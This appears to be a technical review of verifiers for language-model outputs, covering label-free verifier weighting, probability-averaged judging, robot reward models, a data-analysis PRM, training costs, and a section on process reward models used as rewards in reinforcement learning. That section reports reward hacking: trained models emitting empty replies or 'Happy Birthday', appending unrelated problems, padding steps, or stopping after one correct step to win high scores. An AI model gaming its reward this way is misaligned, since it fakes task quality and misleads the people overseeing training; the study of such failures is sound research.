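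Suppose that verifiers A, B and C judge many solutions, half of them right. Each verifier is equally accurate on right and wrong solutions, and their mistakes are independent. A and B agree on 74% of the solutions, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. Pure guessing would produce 50% agreement, so let c be twice the agreement rate minus 1, which gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. If π is a verifier's accuracy, then

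c(A,B) = (2π_A − 1)(2π_B − 1)

and likewise for the other pairs. Multiplying the two values that involve A and dividing by the third leaves only A's accuracy:

(2π_A − 1)² = (0.48 × 0.16) / 0.12 = 0.64

So 2π_A − 1 is 0.8, and A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 60% for C, without anyone checking the solutions. The negative square root would make all three verifiers worse than guessing, so the method assumes that most of them are better than guessing. When the share of right solutions is unknown, the method works it out from three-way patterns of agreement.

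The formula's main weakness is that it relies on the verifiers making independent errors. Two models with the same misconception often agree, and the formula treats this agreement as evidence of accuracy. An earlier method that relied fully on independence did worse than averaging the verifiers' scores in 7 of 10 settings.

FUSE reduces the dependence between verifiers' mistakes by adjusting the cutoff above which each verifier's score counts as approval. If mistakes are independent, certain ratios between three-way and two-way agreement must be equal, so FUSE chooses the cutoffs that bring these ratios closest together. It then estimates the probability that each solution is right and uses those estimates to choose weights for the verifiers' original scores. This method can't correct a misconception that all the verifiers share.

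The evaluation of FUSE used up to 33 open verifiers and 100 solutions per question, generated by an 8B or a 70B Llama model. The table shows average accuracy across five benchmarks of science, mathematics and general knowledge.

| Method | Labels for the task | 8B generator | 70B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | None | 52.3 | 67.6 |
| Average of all scores | None | 60.1 | 77.9 |
| Best single verifier | All, to identify it | 63.1 | 74.2 |
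| Logistic regression | 5% of questions | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| WEAVER | 5% of questions | 64.3 | 81.8 |
| FUSE | None | 64.4 | 81.9 |

FUSE beat the best single verifier in nine of the ten combinations of test and generator, although identifying that verifier required the answer key. Against WEAVER, which learns its weights partly from a small set of labels, FUSE won five and lost five, so the labels gave WEAVER no consistent advantage. FUSE does without labels only on the new task, since its 33 verifiers include reward models that other developers had already trained.

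Using labels from only one subject clearly hurt WEAVER with just one of the two generators. With labels from every test, WEAVER trailed FUSE by 4.3 points with the 8B generator and 3.5 with the 70B one. When WEAVER had labels only from the GPQA science questions and had to judge a mixture of all five tests, the gap grew to 6.8 points with the 8B generator but shrank to 2.8 with the 70B one.

The gains were much smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. For each of 649 questions, FUSE chose among 50 answers by Gemini 3 Pro. It was right 54.3% of the time, compared with 53.5% for the best single verifier, GPT-5.2, and 52.1% for a random choice, which would get about 14 fewer questions right than FUSE. Averaging the verifiers' scores did slightly worse than a random choice, so the verifiers were probably the main limitation on these questions.

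## Software agents and robots: LLM-as-a-Verifier against trained reward models

Software agents and robots produce work that is harder to check than a written solution. An agent's attempt at a task is a long series of commands and their output, and a robot's is recorded as video. Majority voting often isn't possible, since two agents that fix the same bug will usually write different code. Developers have fine-tuned reward models for some of these tasks. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, July 2026) describes a training-free method that did better than two such models on robot videos.

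### Averaging over possible scores

A prompted verifier usually writes a single score, such as 4 out of 5. The model first assigns a probability to every score it could give, but the written score shows only the most likely one, so a lot of information is lost. When Gemini 2.5 Flash compared pairs of attempts at Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, its written scores tied 26.7% of the time.

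Kwok and colleagues instead average all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. They repeat the check K times for each of C criteria and average the results:

R = (1/CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g) φ(v_g)

Here v_g is one of G possible scores, p(v_g) is the probability the model gives it in that check, and φ(v_g) is its numerical value. The main tests use 20 possible scores and eight repeats. The method requires access to these probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

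Suppose the model gives two attempts these probabilities on a five-point scale:

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Written score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 5 | 4.45 |
| Attempt B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 5 | 4.00 |

The written scores tie, but the averages put A ahead because the model has more doubts about B.

One Terminal-Bench task, for example, asks the agent to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. One attempt waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs directly. Another gave up on running the original query on the real database, and instead compared the new query's output with the original's output on a modified copy. The second attempt failed the task's hidden test. Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably identified the flawed comparison, but described the difference in mild terms such as "slightly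 cleaner". Kwok and colleagues scored the pair 100 times.

| Scoring method | Correct attempt ahead | Tie | Faulty attempt ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written score, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Average, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Average, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

With ties broken at random, the written scores would be right about 56 times out of 100, so averaging is still an improvement. But averaging also ranks the faulty attempt higher in 23 to 31 cases, which the written scores never did. Repeating the check should make these reversals rarer, since the correct attempt is usually ahead.

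On pairs of Terminal-Bench attempts, using 20 score probabilities instead of one raised the share of correct rankings from 73.1% to 77.5%. Running 16 checks instead of one raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. The third part of the method splits the question of whether an attempt is correct into three criteria: it meets all the requirements, its output has the right format, and its logs are free of errors. Using each criterion alone gave 75.2% to 76.4% correct rankings, and using all three together gave 78.3%.

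These gains overlap because repeating the check also breaks ties. When averaged over 16 checks, the written scores tied in only 5.5% of comparisons and were about as accurate as a single probability-weighted score.

Kwok and colleagues also argue that a finer scale separates good attempts from bad ones more reliably. They measure this by dividing the average gap between the scores of correct and faulty attempts by the gap's standard deviation. This ratio rose only from 0.775 to 0.799 as the scale became finer. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, that would improve accuracy by less than one percentage point, so most of the benefit of a finer scale probably comes from breaking ties.

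### Choosing among several attempts

To choose the best of several attempts, the method compares them in pairs. It rescales each R to run from 0 to 1 and calculates a preference for attempt i over attempt j:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)))

In the example above, A's rescaled score is 0.86 and B's is 0.75, which gives A a preference of 0.53. The scores can differ by at most 1, so P always lies between 0.27 and 0.73. This limits how much a single mistaken comparison can affect the ranking.

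Comparing every pair among 20 attempts takes 190 comparisons. Kwok and colleagues reduce this with a tournament:

1. Arrange the attempts in a random ring and compare each one with its two neighbours. Every attempt appears once in first position and once in second, so any bias towards one position tends to cancel out.
2. Take the k attempts with the best average preference as pivots.
3. Compare every other attempt with each pivot, and the pivots with one another, skipping pairs already compared.
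4. Choose the attempt with the best average preference over all its comparisons.

For N attempts and k pivots, the tournament takes at most N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, or 105 for 20 attempts and five pivots. In a test on Terminal-Bench with 20 attempts per task, a random attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. The tournament raised this to 65.8% with one pivot and 66.3% with five. Comparing every pair raised it to 67.4%, with about twice as many comparisons as the five-pivot tournament.

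The next table gives the main selection results. SWE-Bench Verified contains 500 real software issues, and MedAgentBench contains medical tasks in a simulated patient record system. The last column gives the ceiling, which is the share of tasks with at least one successful attempt to choose from.

| Test | Attempts per task | Average attempt | Chosen attempt | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 83.1 | 86.5 | 92.1 |
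| SWE-Bench Verified | 3 | 76.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 |
| MedAgentBench | 5 | 70.2 | 73.3 | – |

The verifier achieved 38% of the possible improvement on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-Bench Verified, but the absolute gains are modest. The 3.4-point gain on Terminal-Bench amounts to three tasks. On SWE-Bench Verified, the verifier selected from three attempts per issue, each by a different model, and solved seven more issues than the best of those models, Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 76.8% on its own.

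Gemini 2.5 Flash improved the Terminal-Bench score by checking the work of GPT-5.5, a much newer and stronger model, so a verifier evidently doesn't need to be as capable as the model it checks. With Claude Opus 4.6 and different agent software, selection raised the score from 74.7% to 79.4%.

Only the robot tests include trained verifiers, so the coding and medical tests can't show whether fine-tuning one would have worked better.

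### RoboReward and Robometer

Most recordings of robots show successful demonstrations, which teach a verifier little about failure. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, therefore turned successful examples into failures by changing the instruction or cutting the video short so that the task looked unfinished. For example, they might pair a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with the instruction "clean the pot on the stove". Models wrote the new instructions and filtered out bad examples. The team also added recordings of real robot trials that people had already scored for progress.

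This produced 45,072 training examples, each scored from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Lee and colleagues used them to fine-tune two sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts video. They tested a range of models on RoboRewardBench, a set of 2,831 examples checked by people. The figures are average errors in points on the 1 to 5 scale, so lower is better.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
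| RoboReward-8B | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini, prompted | 0.691 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.811 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.845 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, prompted | 0.892 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, prompted | 1.032 |
| RoboReward-4B, trained without the artificial failures | 1.450 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped at both sizes, although GPT-5 mini came close to the best trained model with only a prompt. The choice of training examples mattered as much as having labels. Without the artificial failures, training made the 4B model considerably worse than it was before training (last row), even though the data still included some real failures.

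Lee and colleagues also used RoboReward-8B's scores as rewards to train a real robot arm. Its success rate rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. The arm reached 75% and 90% with rewards from a person, and 10% and 45% with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a prompted Google robotics model. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

Failed attempts are difficult to score because a robot can make progress and then undo it, for example by dropping an object. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by training a 4B model to compare two videos. They assume that a successful attempt is better than a failed one, a video of the requested task is better than one of another task, and a normal video is better than one in which part of the action runs backwards. These comparisons need no new human judgments, although people had to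 mark where the task ended in ten videos from each data source.

Robometer's training set contains over a million videos of robots and people, including RoboReward's 45,000 examples. Robometer also learns to estimate progress from successful demonstrations, where the target for frame t of T is t/T. It assigns probabilities to ten progress levels and takes the weighted average, much as Kwok and colleagues do with scores.

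Liang and colleagues tested how well verifiers ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, using new videos from three institutions. On a scale from −1 to 1, Robometer scored 0.64 and RoboReward-8B scored 0.47. A version of Robometer trained only to estimate progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons without real failures to its training raised the score to 0.54, and including failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

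Training-free methods did badly in the same test. One that prompts GPT-5 mini scored 0.19. Another, *TOPReward* (2026), scored 0.13 with an 8B model. Its reward is the probability that the model answers "True" when asked whether the video shows the completed task.

### The direct comparison on robot videos

Kwok and colleagues got a very different result four months later. Their verifier was Qwen 3.6 35B, a general model that accepts video, with no fine-tuning for robotics. They tested it on 500 pairs of videos from RoboRewardBench. Each pair showed two attempts at the same instruction, and the model had to judge which attempt had made more progress.

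| Verifier | Robotics fine-tuning | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, eight checks | None | 87.4% |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, one check | None | 81.5% |
| RoboReward-8B | About 45,000 examples | 81.4% |
| Robometer-4B | Over a million videos | 78.8% |
| TOPReward | None | 74.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, written scores | None | 70.8% |

Whether the untrained model, Qwen 3.6, beats the trained models depends on the scoring rule. With ordinary written scores, it is well behind both. With averaged scores, it matches RoboReward-8B after a single check, and repeating the check eight times adds six points, for a final lead of 30 pairs out of 500.

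TOPReward also uses probabilities, but Kwok and colleagues found that its probability of "True" often reaches nearly 1 early in a video, after which it can't distinguish a robot that finishes the task from one that later fails. A 20-point scale makes such differences easier to represent.

This is strong evidence that a user can get good robot verification without robotics labels, but it doesn't show that the labels are worthless. Qwen 3.6 35B has more than four times as many parameters as RoboReward-8B and almost nine times as many as Robometer-4B, and it is newer than the models those two were built on. The method needs no labelled examples, but people still had to write its evaluation criteria.

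The trained models might also improve with the same scoring rule. RoboReward-8B normally gives whole-number scores from 1 to 5, so it too is likely to produce ties. When Kwok and colleagues averaged its score probabilities over eight checks, its average error on RoboRewardBench fell from 1.11 to 0.72. They didn't report how many pairs it ranked correctly with this change, which would be the fairest comparison with their verifier. Robometer already averages over its ten progress levels, so it probably has less to gain.

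(Lee and colleagues' own error for RoboReward-8B, 0.665, is lower than both of these figures. They averaged over groups of data and may have used a different set of examples, so the 0.72 is comparable only with the 1.11.)

The ranking of the two trained models also depends on the test. RoboReward beats Robometer on RoboRewardBench, which comes from the same collections as RoboReward's training data but has different tasks. Robometer does better on Liang and colleagues' new videos, which come from places that neither model had seen. LLM-as-a-Verifier's lead might be larger or smaller on those videos.

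Kwok and colleagues also measured how consistently each verifier's score rose during an attempt, which matters for monitoring a robot or using the score as a training reward. On 500 robot videos, the rank correlation between score and time was 0.966 for their method, 0.877 for RoboReward-8B and 0.780 for Robometer-4B.

A verifier could get a perfect correlation by scoring only how much time had passed, so a high correlation is limited evidence of the verifier's quality. On Terminal-Bench, the correlation was 0.848 for successful attempts and still 0.769 for failed ones. The scores of failed attempts may rise only slightly, but a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the rise. Someone trying to spot failing attempts would need to look at the size of the score as well as its direction.

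### A trained verifier for data analysis

Data analysis provides the strongest case here for training a specialised verifier. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions about data files by writing and running code. They first used existing PRMs, including ThinkPRM, GenPRM and Qwen's 72B PRM, to choose among an agent's attempts. None beat majority voting, which is possible here because many of the questions have short answers.

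The PRMs made two kinds of mistake, one of which was missing silent errors, where the code runs normally but gives the wrong result. In one example, an agent claimed to have drawn a 5.5 km risk zone around proposed roads on a map. The program saved the image without an error message, but the zone wasn't in it. A PRM that read only the code and its output marked the step correct.

Existing PRMs also penalized useful exploration. An agent that hasn't seen a file may guess a column name, get an error message, and use it to find the right name. The PRMs often gave such steps very low scores, even in attempts that ended with the right answer.

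Qiu and colleagues trained a 4B verifier, DataPRM, to deal with both problems. It can run its own code on the data and query other models about documents and images. It scores each step 1 if it is correct, 0 if it contains an error the agent can't recover from, and 0.5 if the agent can correct the error. The failed guess at a column name would get 0.5.

DataPRM needed over 7,000 training examples, which a language model labelled. Qwen3-235B first wrote four attempts at each task, and the team kept the tasks on which the final answers differed. Qwen3-235B then annotated the steps and described what had gone wrong. Human experts checked the resulting categories of error, which became examples in the instructions for DeepSeek-V3.2, the model that assigned the final labels. In a manual check of 100 labels, 86% were right.

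In the main test, each verifier chose among 16 attempts by Qwen3-235B at each task. The tasks came from two collections, DABStep and ScienceAgentBench. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Verifier | DABStep | ScienceAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| DataPRM, 4B | 40.9 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, judging its own attempts | 39.8 | 24.4 |
| Majority voting | 38.0 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | 36.9 | 24.4 |
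| GenPRM-32B | 34.2 | 20.5 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 34.0 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 29.1 | 20.5 |

The PRMs trained on mathematics performed poorly. Qwen's 72B PRM scored 31.3% on DABStep when choosing among eight attempts, but only 29.1% when choosing among 16. ThinkPRM had transferred well from mathematics to physics and programming, but it solved fewer tasks than majority voting on both collections.

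DataPRM's advantage over prompted verifiers is much smaller. It solved five more of the 450 DABStep tasks than Qwen3-235B did when judging its own attempts, and one more of the 78 ScienceAgentBench tasks. Those margins are too small to show that training gives higher accuracy. DataPRM matched a prompted model 58 times its size, which is a better argument for it. It also did better on both benchmarks than DeepSeek-V3.2, which labelled its training data.

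Filtering the training data didn't help DataPRM, although it had worked well for Qwen's mathematical PRMs. With 16 attempts, DataPRM solved 40.9% of the DABStep tasks when trained on all the data and between 39.3% and 40.0% after three kinds of filtering. Qiu and colleagues think the filters removed useful variety along with the bad examples.

Some of what made DataPRM work is also available without training. A version that reasoned about each step but couldn't run code solved 38.9% of the DABStep tasks. Letting it run code raised this to 39.8%, and adding the intermediate score of 0.5 brought it to 40.9%. In a separate experiment, a prompted Qwen3-30B-A3B also chose better attempts when it could run code, and better still when it could do so several times. Kwok and colleagues' scoring rule came out three months after DataPRM, so the prompted verifiers in the table didn't use it either.

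## Using each verifier as a reward in training

When a verifier only chooses among finished solutions, its mistakes do limited damage, because the model that wrote them wasn't trained to score well with that verifier. In reinforcement learning, each update makes the model more likely to write whatever the verifier scores highly. If the verifier wrongly approves some kind of bad solution, training tends to make that kind more common. The reward then rises without the solutions improving, which is called reward hacking.

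Training can make even a very rare kind of bad response common if the verifier rewards it. Suppose that one response in 10,000 is of a useless kind that the verifier scores highly, and that each update raises the odds of producing it by 10%. After 100 updates, the odds have grown almost 14,000-fold, and 58% of responses are useless. A benchmark of 3,400 fixed solutions would probably contain no examples of this kind, so the verifier's score there would not reveal the problem.

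*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) used two published PRMs as rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning. Training drove the reward close to its maximum, while accuracy stayed below about 4%.

### PURE: rewarding the lowest step score

A PRM gives many scores per solution, so a developer has to decide how to turn them into a reward. The usual rule in reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of all the rewards from that step onwards. *Stop Summation* blames this rule for much of the hacking and proposes a method called PURE, which uses the lowest score instead. If step w has the lowest score in a solution of n steps, the credit for step t is

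Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w

Gₜ = 0 if t > w

Take the tank solution, with its scores of 0.98, 0.15 and 0.97. Under the sum rule the three steps get credits of 2.10, 1.12 and 0.97. Under PURE they get 0.15, 0.15 and 0. Adding a harmless fourth step that scores 0.97 would raise the first step's credit to 3.07 under the sum rule, but leave it at 0.15 under PURE. (In practice PURE uses a smooth approximation to the minimum.)

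On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with summed rewards collapsed at about step 25. The PRM gave high scores to remarks about how to approach a problem and low scores to faulty calculations, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. With the lowest-score rule, the model reached an average of 49.3% on five mathematics tests, up from 39.5% before training. A model trained on final answers alone reached 48.3% and needed about three times as many steps to match the PRM-trained model's accuracy on MATH problems.

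But the lowest-score version also failed, at about step 270. The model began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, and the PRM scored these responses highly. A PRM of this kind processes text from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening can't depend on whether a solution follows.

This PRM had done well on two tests with fixed solutions, neither of which included a response like "Happy Birthday". Its ProcessBench F1 was 57.5, slightly above that of the earlier 7B PRM trained on the same human labels from PRM800K. When it chose among 1,024 attempts at each MATH problem, it picked a right answer 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for majority voting.

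Checking the final answers to a random 10% of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from one 40-question test, on which the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. But the combination also scored highest with two other Qwen models, by 2 to 3 points. All these figures come from the best model saved during each run, so runs that later collapsed look better than they were.

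### uPRM and its supervised counterpart

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses PURE's code and lowest-score rule in a more controlled experiment. It compares uPRM with its supervised counterpart, which learned from the same solutions but with PRM800K's human labels. Each PRM supplied the reward for training three Qwen models on the harder MATH problems. The developers ran every combination three times, for up to 532 updates.

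The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests: MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. An asterisk means that at least one run collapsed and the developers used the last model saved before the collapse.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 47.7 | 52.6 | 43.2 |
| Supervised PRM | No usable model | No usable model | 45.8* |
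| Supervised PRM, plus answers to 10% of problems | 47.2* | No usable model | 46.5* |
| uPRM | 48.6* | 54.3 | 47.3 |
| uPRM, plus answers to 10% of problems | 48.2* | 54.1 | 47.2 |

Training with the supervised PRM as the reward collapsed in under 50 updates on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but lasted several hundred on the 1.5B model. Training with uPRM ran to completion on both mathematical models with no sign of reward hacking. On the general model, Qwen2.5-7B, training failed with both PRMs, at around update 30 with the supervised PRM and around update 100 with uPRM.

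uPRM also beat training on final answers, by 4.1 points on the 1.5B model, 1.7 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.9 on Qwen2.5-7B. Scores on a single test typically varied by about a point between runs, so the 0.9-point lead is weak evidence. uPRM's lead over the supervised PRM on the 1.5B model comes mostly from Minerva Math, and the supervised PRM was slightly ahead on MATH-500. The clearer advantage of uPRM is that training against it lasted longer.

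The two PRMs also failed in different ways. When trained against the supervised PRM, the models ended up writing empty or almost empty responses, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. When trained against uPRM, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write one correct step and stop. Asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only that 2n − 7 = 3 or 2n − 7 = −3. uPRM scored this response 0.99. The step is correct, and a PRM that scores only correctness cannot penalise a solution for being unfinished.

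To find out why uPRM was harder to hack, its developers trained a third PRM by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but on labels that uPRM had produced. If the training procedure had made the difference, this PRM should have failed in the same way as the supervised one. Instead, Qwen2.5-7B gave no empty responses and learned to put a complete solution into a single long step. The developers conclude that the kind of hacking depends mainly on the pattern of the labels. They don't know which feature of uPRM's labels is responsible, and they describe their explanation as incomplete.

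The experiment is good evidence that training without labels can produce a usable reward, but it doesn't show that human labels generally produce a fragile one. PURE's PRM learned from the same human labels and lasted until about step 270 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. PURE's developers halved the learning rate when they used no final answers, which may explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because both teams used the same learning rate when they checked 10% of the answers, and the uPRM team's supervised PRM still collapsed. The two supervised PRMs also started from different base models, which may matter as much as the labels.

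The answer checks that stabilised training in PURE did not reliably prevent the collapse here. In one run on the 1.5B model, the collapse happened earlier with the checks than without them.

### ScalePRM: hacking a verifier that explains itself

A PRM that writes out its reasoning reads the whole response before giving a verdict, so it might be harder to fool. *ScalePRM* tests this with a 14B verifier that explains its judgment of each step. The verifier's training labels came from Qwen3-32B, which checked each solution 16 times without an answer key.

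Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B against this verifier failed at first. After attempting the problem, the model added an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the verifier gave full marks for the addition. The reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. The developers stopped this by rewarding a response only if it had exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer.

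The model padded its solutions when the developers also rewarded the share of steps that the verifier marked correct. If one step in four is wrong, the share is 75%. Splitting the three correct steps into twelve raises it to 92% without fixing the wrong one. The model learned to split steps this way, and its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39. The format rules don't prevent padding, but a reward based only on the verifier's final verdict gives no bonus for extra steps.

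In the main run, the reward was based on the verifier's final verdict and the format rules. The trained model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for training on final answers and 34.5% before reinforcement learning, and it beat final-answer training on all six. Training with a version of the verifier that judged the steps without written reasoning gave an average of only 44.1%, so most of the gain over final-answer training seems to depend on that reasoning.

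That result shows that a trained verifier can replace an answer key, but it is little evidence that rewarding individual steps helps. A smaller comparison on three of the tests provides some. One variant skipped any update that would have reinforced a step marked wrong or discouraged a step marked correct. It scored 44.0%, compared with 41.1% when using the final verdict alone.

### Rewards from models with no further training

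Kwok and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on MATH with an extra reward from LLM-as-a-Verifier, which averages over the scores a model might give. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared Qwen3-8B's 16 attempts at each problem, and these comparisons determined a small part of the reward. The rest depended on whether the answer and format were correct.

The verifier's extra reward is most useful when every attempt at a problem fails. Training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, so 16 wrong answers with equal rewards provide no training signal. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in 72% of groups. A verifier can still give the highest reward to the attempt with the best reasoning.

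Adding the verifier's reward to the rewards for correctness and format reduced the number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy by about 10%, averaged over three runs. This saving doesn't include the verifier's own computation. The benefit was larger for a robot model on one simulated task, where training needed a little over half as many steps and the final success rate rose from 69% to 76%. Both experiments kept the usual reward for success, so they don't show whether the verifier would resist reward hacking if it were the only reward.

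Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, use a second model as the only reward. It gives no verdict. The reward is higher when the second model finds the response more likely. In its simplest form, for a response y of S tokens to a prompt x, it is

R = (1/S) Σₛ log p(yₛ | x, y₁, …, yₛ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the second model assigns to each token, given everything before it. If it gives four tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the reward is −0.28. Lowering the 0.5 to 0.01 brings the reward down to −1.26, so one surprising word can cost a lot. The main experiments reward each token separately, which shows the model where a response goes wrong.

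Gorbett and Shirazi tested this on open-ended instructions, such as requests for advice or explanations, and not on mathematics. Two language models judged the responses to 805 prompts. The trained models, with 0.5B to 1.5B parameters, beat the versions from before this training in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons, counting ties as half. For three of the models, they also tried a reward based on the model's confidence in its own answers. The second model's probabilities worked better on all three, although the difference was small for two that had already been trained to follow instructions.

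The method won 44.0% of comparisons against a version of one model trained on labelled preferences. This is below the 50% that a match would require, although Gorbett and Shirazi describe it as matching the labelled method.

Some of the gain may have little to do with the second model's judgment. Even with a randomly initialised second model, which has not been trained on any text, the main model won 55.8% of comparisons with its version from before this training. Trained second models raised this to between about 59% and 70%, and stronger ones generally did better.

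A likely response can also be false. One trained model correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital, but wrongly added that it was the country's largest city and lay on the northern coast. Training lasted one pass through 5,000 prompts, and the developers acknowledge that longer training might push a model towards imitating the second model's style.

### Missing comparisons

None of the studies covered here trains the same model against both a training-free verifier and a PRM fine-tuned on human step labels. The nearest comparison outside mathematics is the robot-arm experiment described earlier, in which RoboReward's scores worked better as rewards than a prompted Google model's scores. But RoboReward scores whole videos, and the two reward models differ in much more than fine-tuning.

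In mathematics, *ScalePRM* compares its PRM with two rewards that need no trained verifier. One treats the most common of the model's 16 answers as correct, and the other rewards the model's confidence. With both, test accuracy collapsed after about 150 steps, as the model learned to repeat the same wrong answer or to give wrong answers confidently. With the PRM, which was trained on Qwen3-32B's labels, accuracy did not collapse once the format rules were in place.

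*ScalePRM* concludes that repeated checking is better used to label training data than as a direct reward. However, both rewards that failed came from the model being trained, so training could have reinforced that model's own errors. A fairer test would have compared Qwen3-32B's repeated checks, used directly as the reward, with the PRM trained on those checks, under the same format rules.

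## Costs and access: one-time labels against repeated model calls

A single reinforcement learning run can call a verifier hundreds of thousands of times. A full run in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* had 532 updates, with eight responses to each of 64 problems per update, or about 272,000 responses to score. At a tenth of a cent per check, scoring them would cost about $272, while a teacher checking 500 homework solutions would pay 50 cents.

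A PRM has a fixed cost for labels and training, but each check is cheap because the model usually reads a solution once and outputs only scores. A training-free verifier costs little to set up but more to run, especially if it writes out its reasoning or checks a solution in pieces.

### The break-even point

Let F be the PRM's fixed cost, p its cost per check, and v the training-free verifier's cost per check. After n checks the PRM has cost F + pn and the training-free verifier vn. The two are equal when

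n = F / (v − p)

As an illustration, assume that labels and training cost $20,000, a PRM check costs $0.0001 and a training-free check costs $0.0021. The PRM breaks even after 10 million checks, or about 37 training runs of the size above. Against a reasoning model that costs $0.0201 per check, the PRM breaks even after 1 million checks, or about four runs.

Each retraining adds a cost that the PRM has to recover through further checks. If a new generation of models makes this PRM unreliable after 3 million checks, its owner has spent $20,300 on work that the cheaper training-free verifier would have done for $6,300. A PRM that needs new labels for each of five tasks has to run 10 million checks on each task to break even. But if the old labels are still good and retraining costs only $200, the new PRM pays for itself after 100,000 checks.

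Falling prices also favour the training-free verifier. If its cost per check halves and the PRM's stays the same, the break-even point rises from 10 million to 21 million checks.

For many users the one-time cost F is zero, because someone else has already paid it. Anyone can download Qwen's 7B PRM, and if it is accurate enough for their task, it is cheaper from the first check. F is also lower when a model supplies the labels. The Qwen team trained one PRM on 860,000 solutions labelled by a prompted model. If the alternative is to keep using that prompted model, such a PRM breaks even after checking somewhat more than 860,000 solutions.

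The formula assumes that the two verifiers are equally accurate, which they rarely are. If the PRM misjudges 2% more solutions and each mistake costs ten cents, that adds $0.002 to the average cost of a check. In the first example, this cancels the whole saving, so the PRM never breaks even.

### Labels and training

Pandit and colleagues report over 500 hours of expert work to label 1,860 steps for Hard2Verify, the test of competition proofs, or about 16 minutes per step. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 to review, and the longest took up to four hours. The annotators could use the internet, mathematical software and language models, so these times don't reflect unaided work.

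Training labels could cost less than Hard2Verify's because they don't need three rounds of review, and grading alone took just under ten minutes per step. Most school problems are also much quicker to read than Olympiad proofs. But at Hard2Verify's full rate, even the 8,100 step labels behind ThinkPRM would take about 2,200 hours, or roughly $109,000 at an illustrative $50 an hour.

Training is cheap compared with expert labelling. uPRM, which uses no labels, trained in about 5.5 hours on eight H200 chips (44 chip-hours), while the supervised version took 4.25 hours (34 chip-hours). If a chip-hour costs $3, training without labels costs $30 more, about the same as paying an expert $50 an hour to label two Hard2Verify steps.

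### What a check costs

Checking a solution block by block means reading the early blocks many times. If a solution has ten blocks of 100 tokens and the model reads each block together with all the earlier ones, it reads

100 + 200 + … + 1,000 = 5,500 tokens

against 1,000 in a single pass. With n equal blocks the ratio is (n + 1)/2, so a solution twice as long costs nearly four times as much to read. The model also has to read the problem and the instructions again at each block. A server that stores its intermediate results for text it has already processed can avoid much of this, though not the cost of writing a separate verdict for each block.

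Fang and colleagues measured the costs of Graph of Verification (GoV) with Qwen2.5-32B, at about $0.30 per million tokens read and $0.90 per million written.

| Task | Method | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 GSM8K solutions | Single pass | 210,860 | 42,157 | $0.101 |
| | GoV | 578,592 | 208,820 | $0.362 |
| 500 number triangles | Single pass | 237,654 | 76,622 | $0.140 |
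| | GoV | 264,687 | 1,388,141 | $1.329 |

GoV costs 3.6 times as much as a single pass on GSM8K and 9.5 times as much on the triangles. Each check on the triangles contains only one addition, so the total input is hardly longer than in a single pass. But the model writes an explanation for every sum, and output accounts for 94% of the cost on this task.

GoV is not expensive compared with voting. At the same prices, eight single-pass votes on the GSM8K solutions would cost about $0.37 if the provider charged for reading each solution once, and $0.81 if it charged for all eight readings. GoV was also more accurate than voting with this model.

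These amounts are small compared with the price of expert labels. GoV costs $0.0009 per solution on GSM8K, so scoring 272,000 equally short responses would cost about $250. If a PRM check costs $0.0001, a PRM trained on $109,000 of labels would need about 136 million checks to break even with GoV, or about 500 training runs of that size. A PRM trained like uPRM, with $132 of computing and no labels, would break even after 165,000 checks, before the end of the first run.

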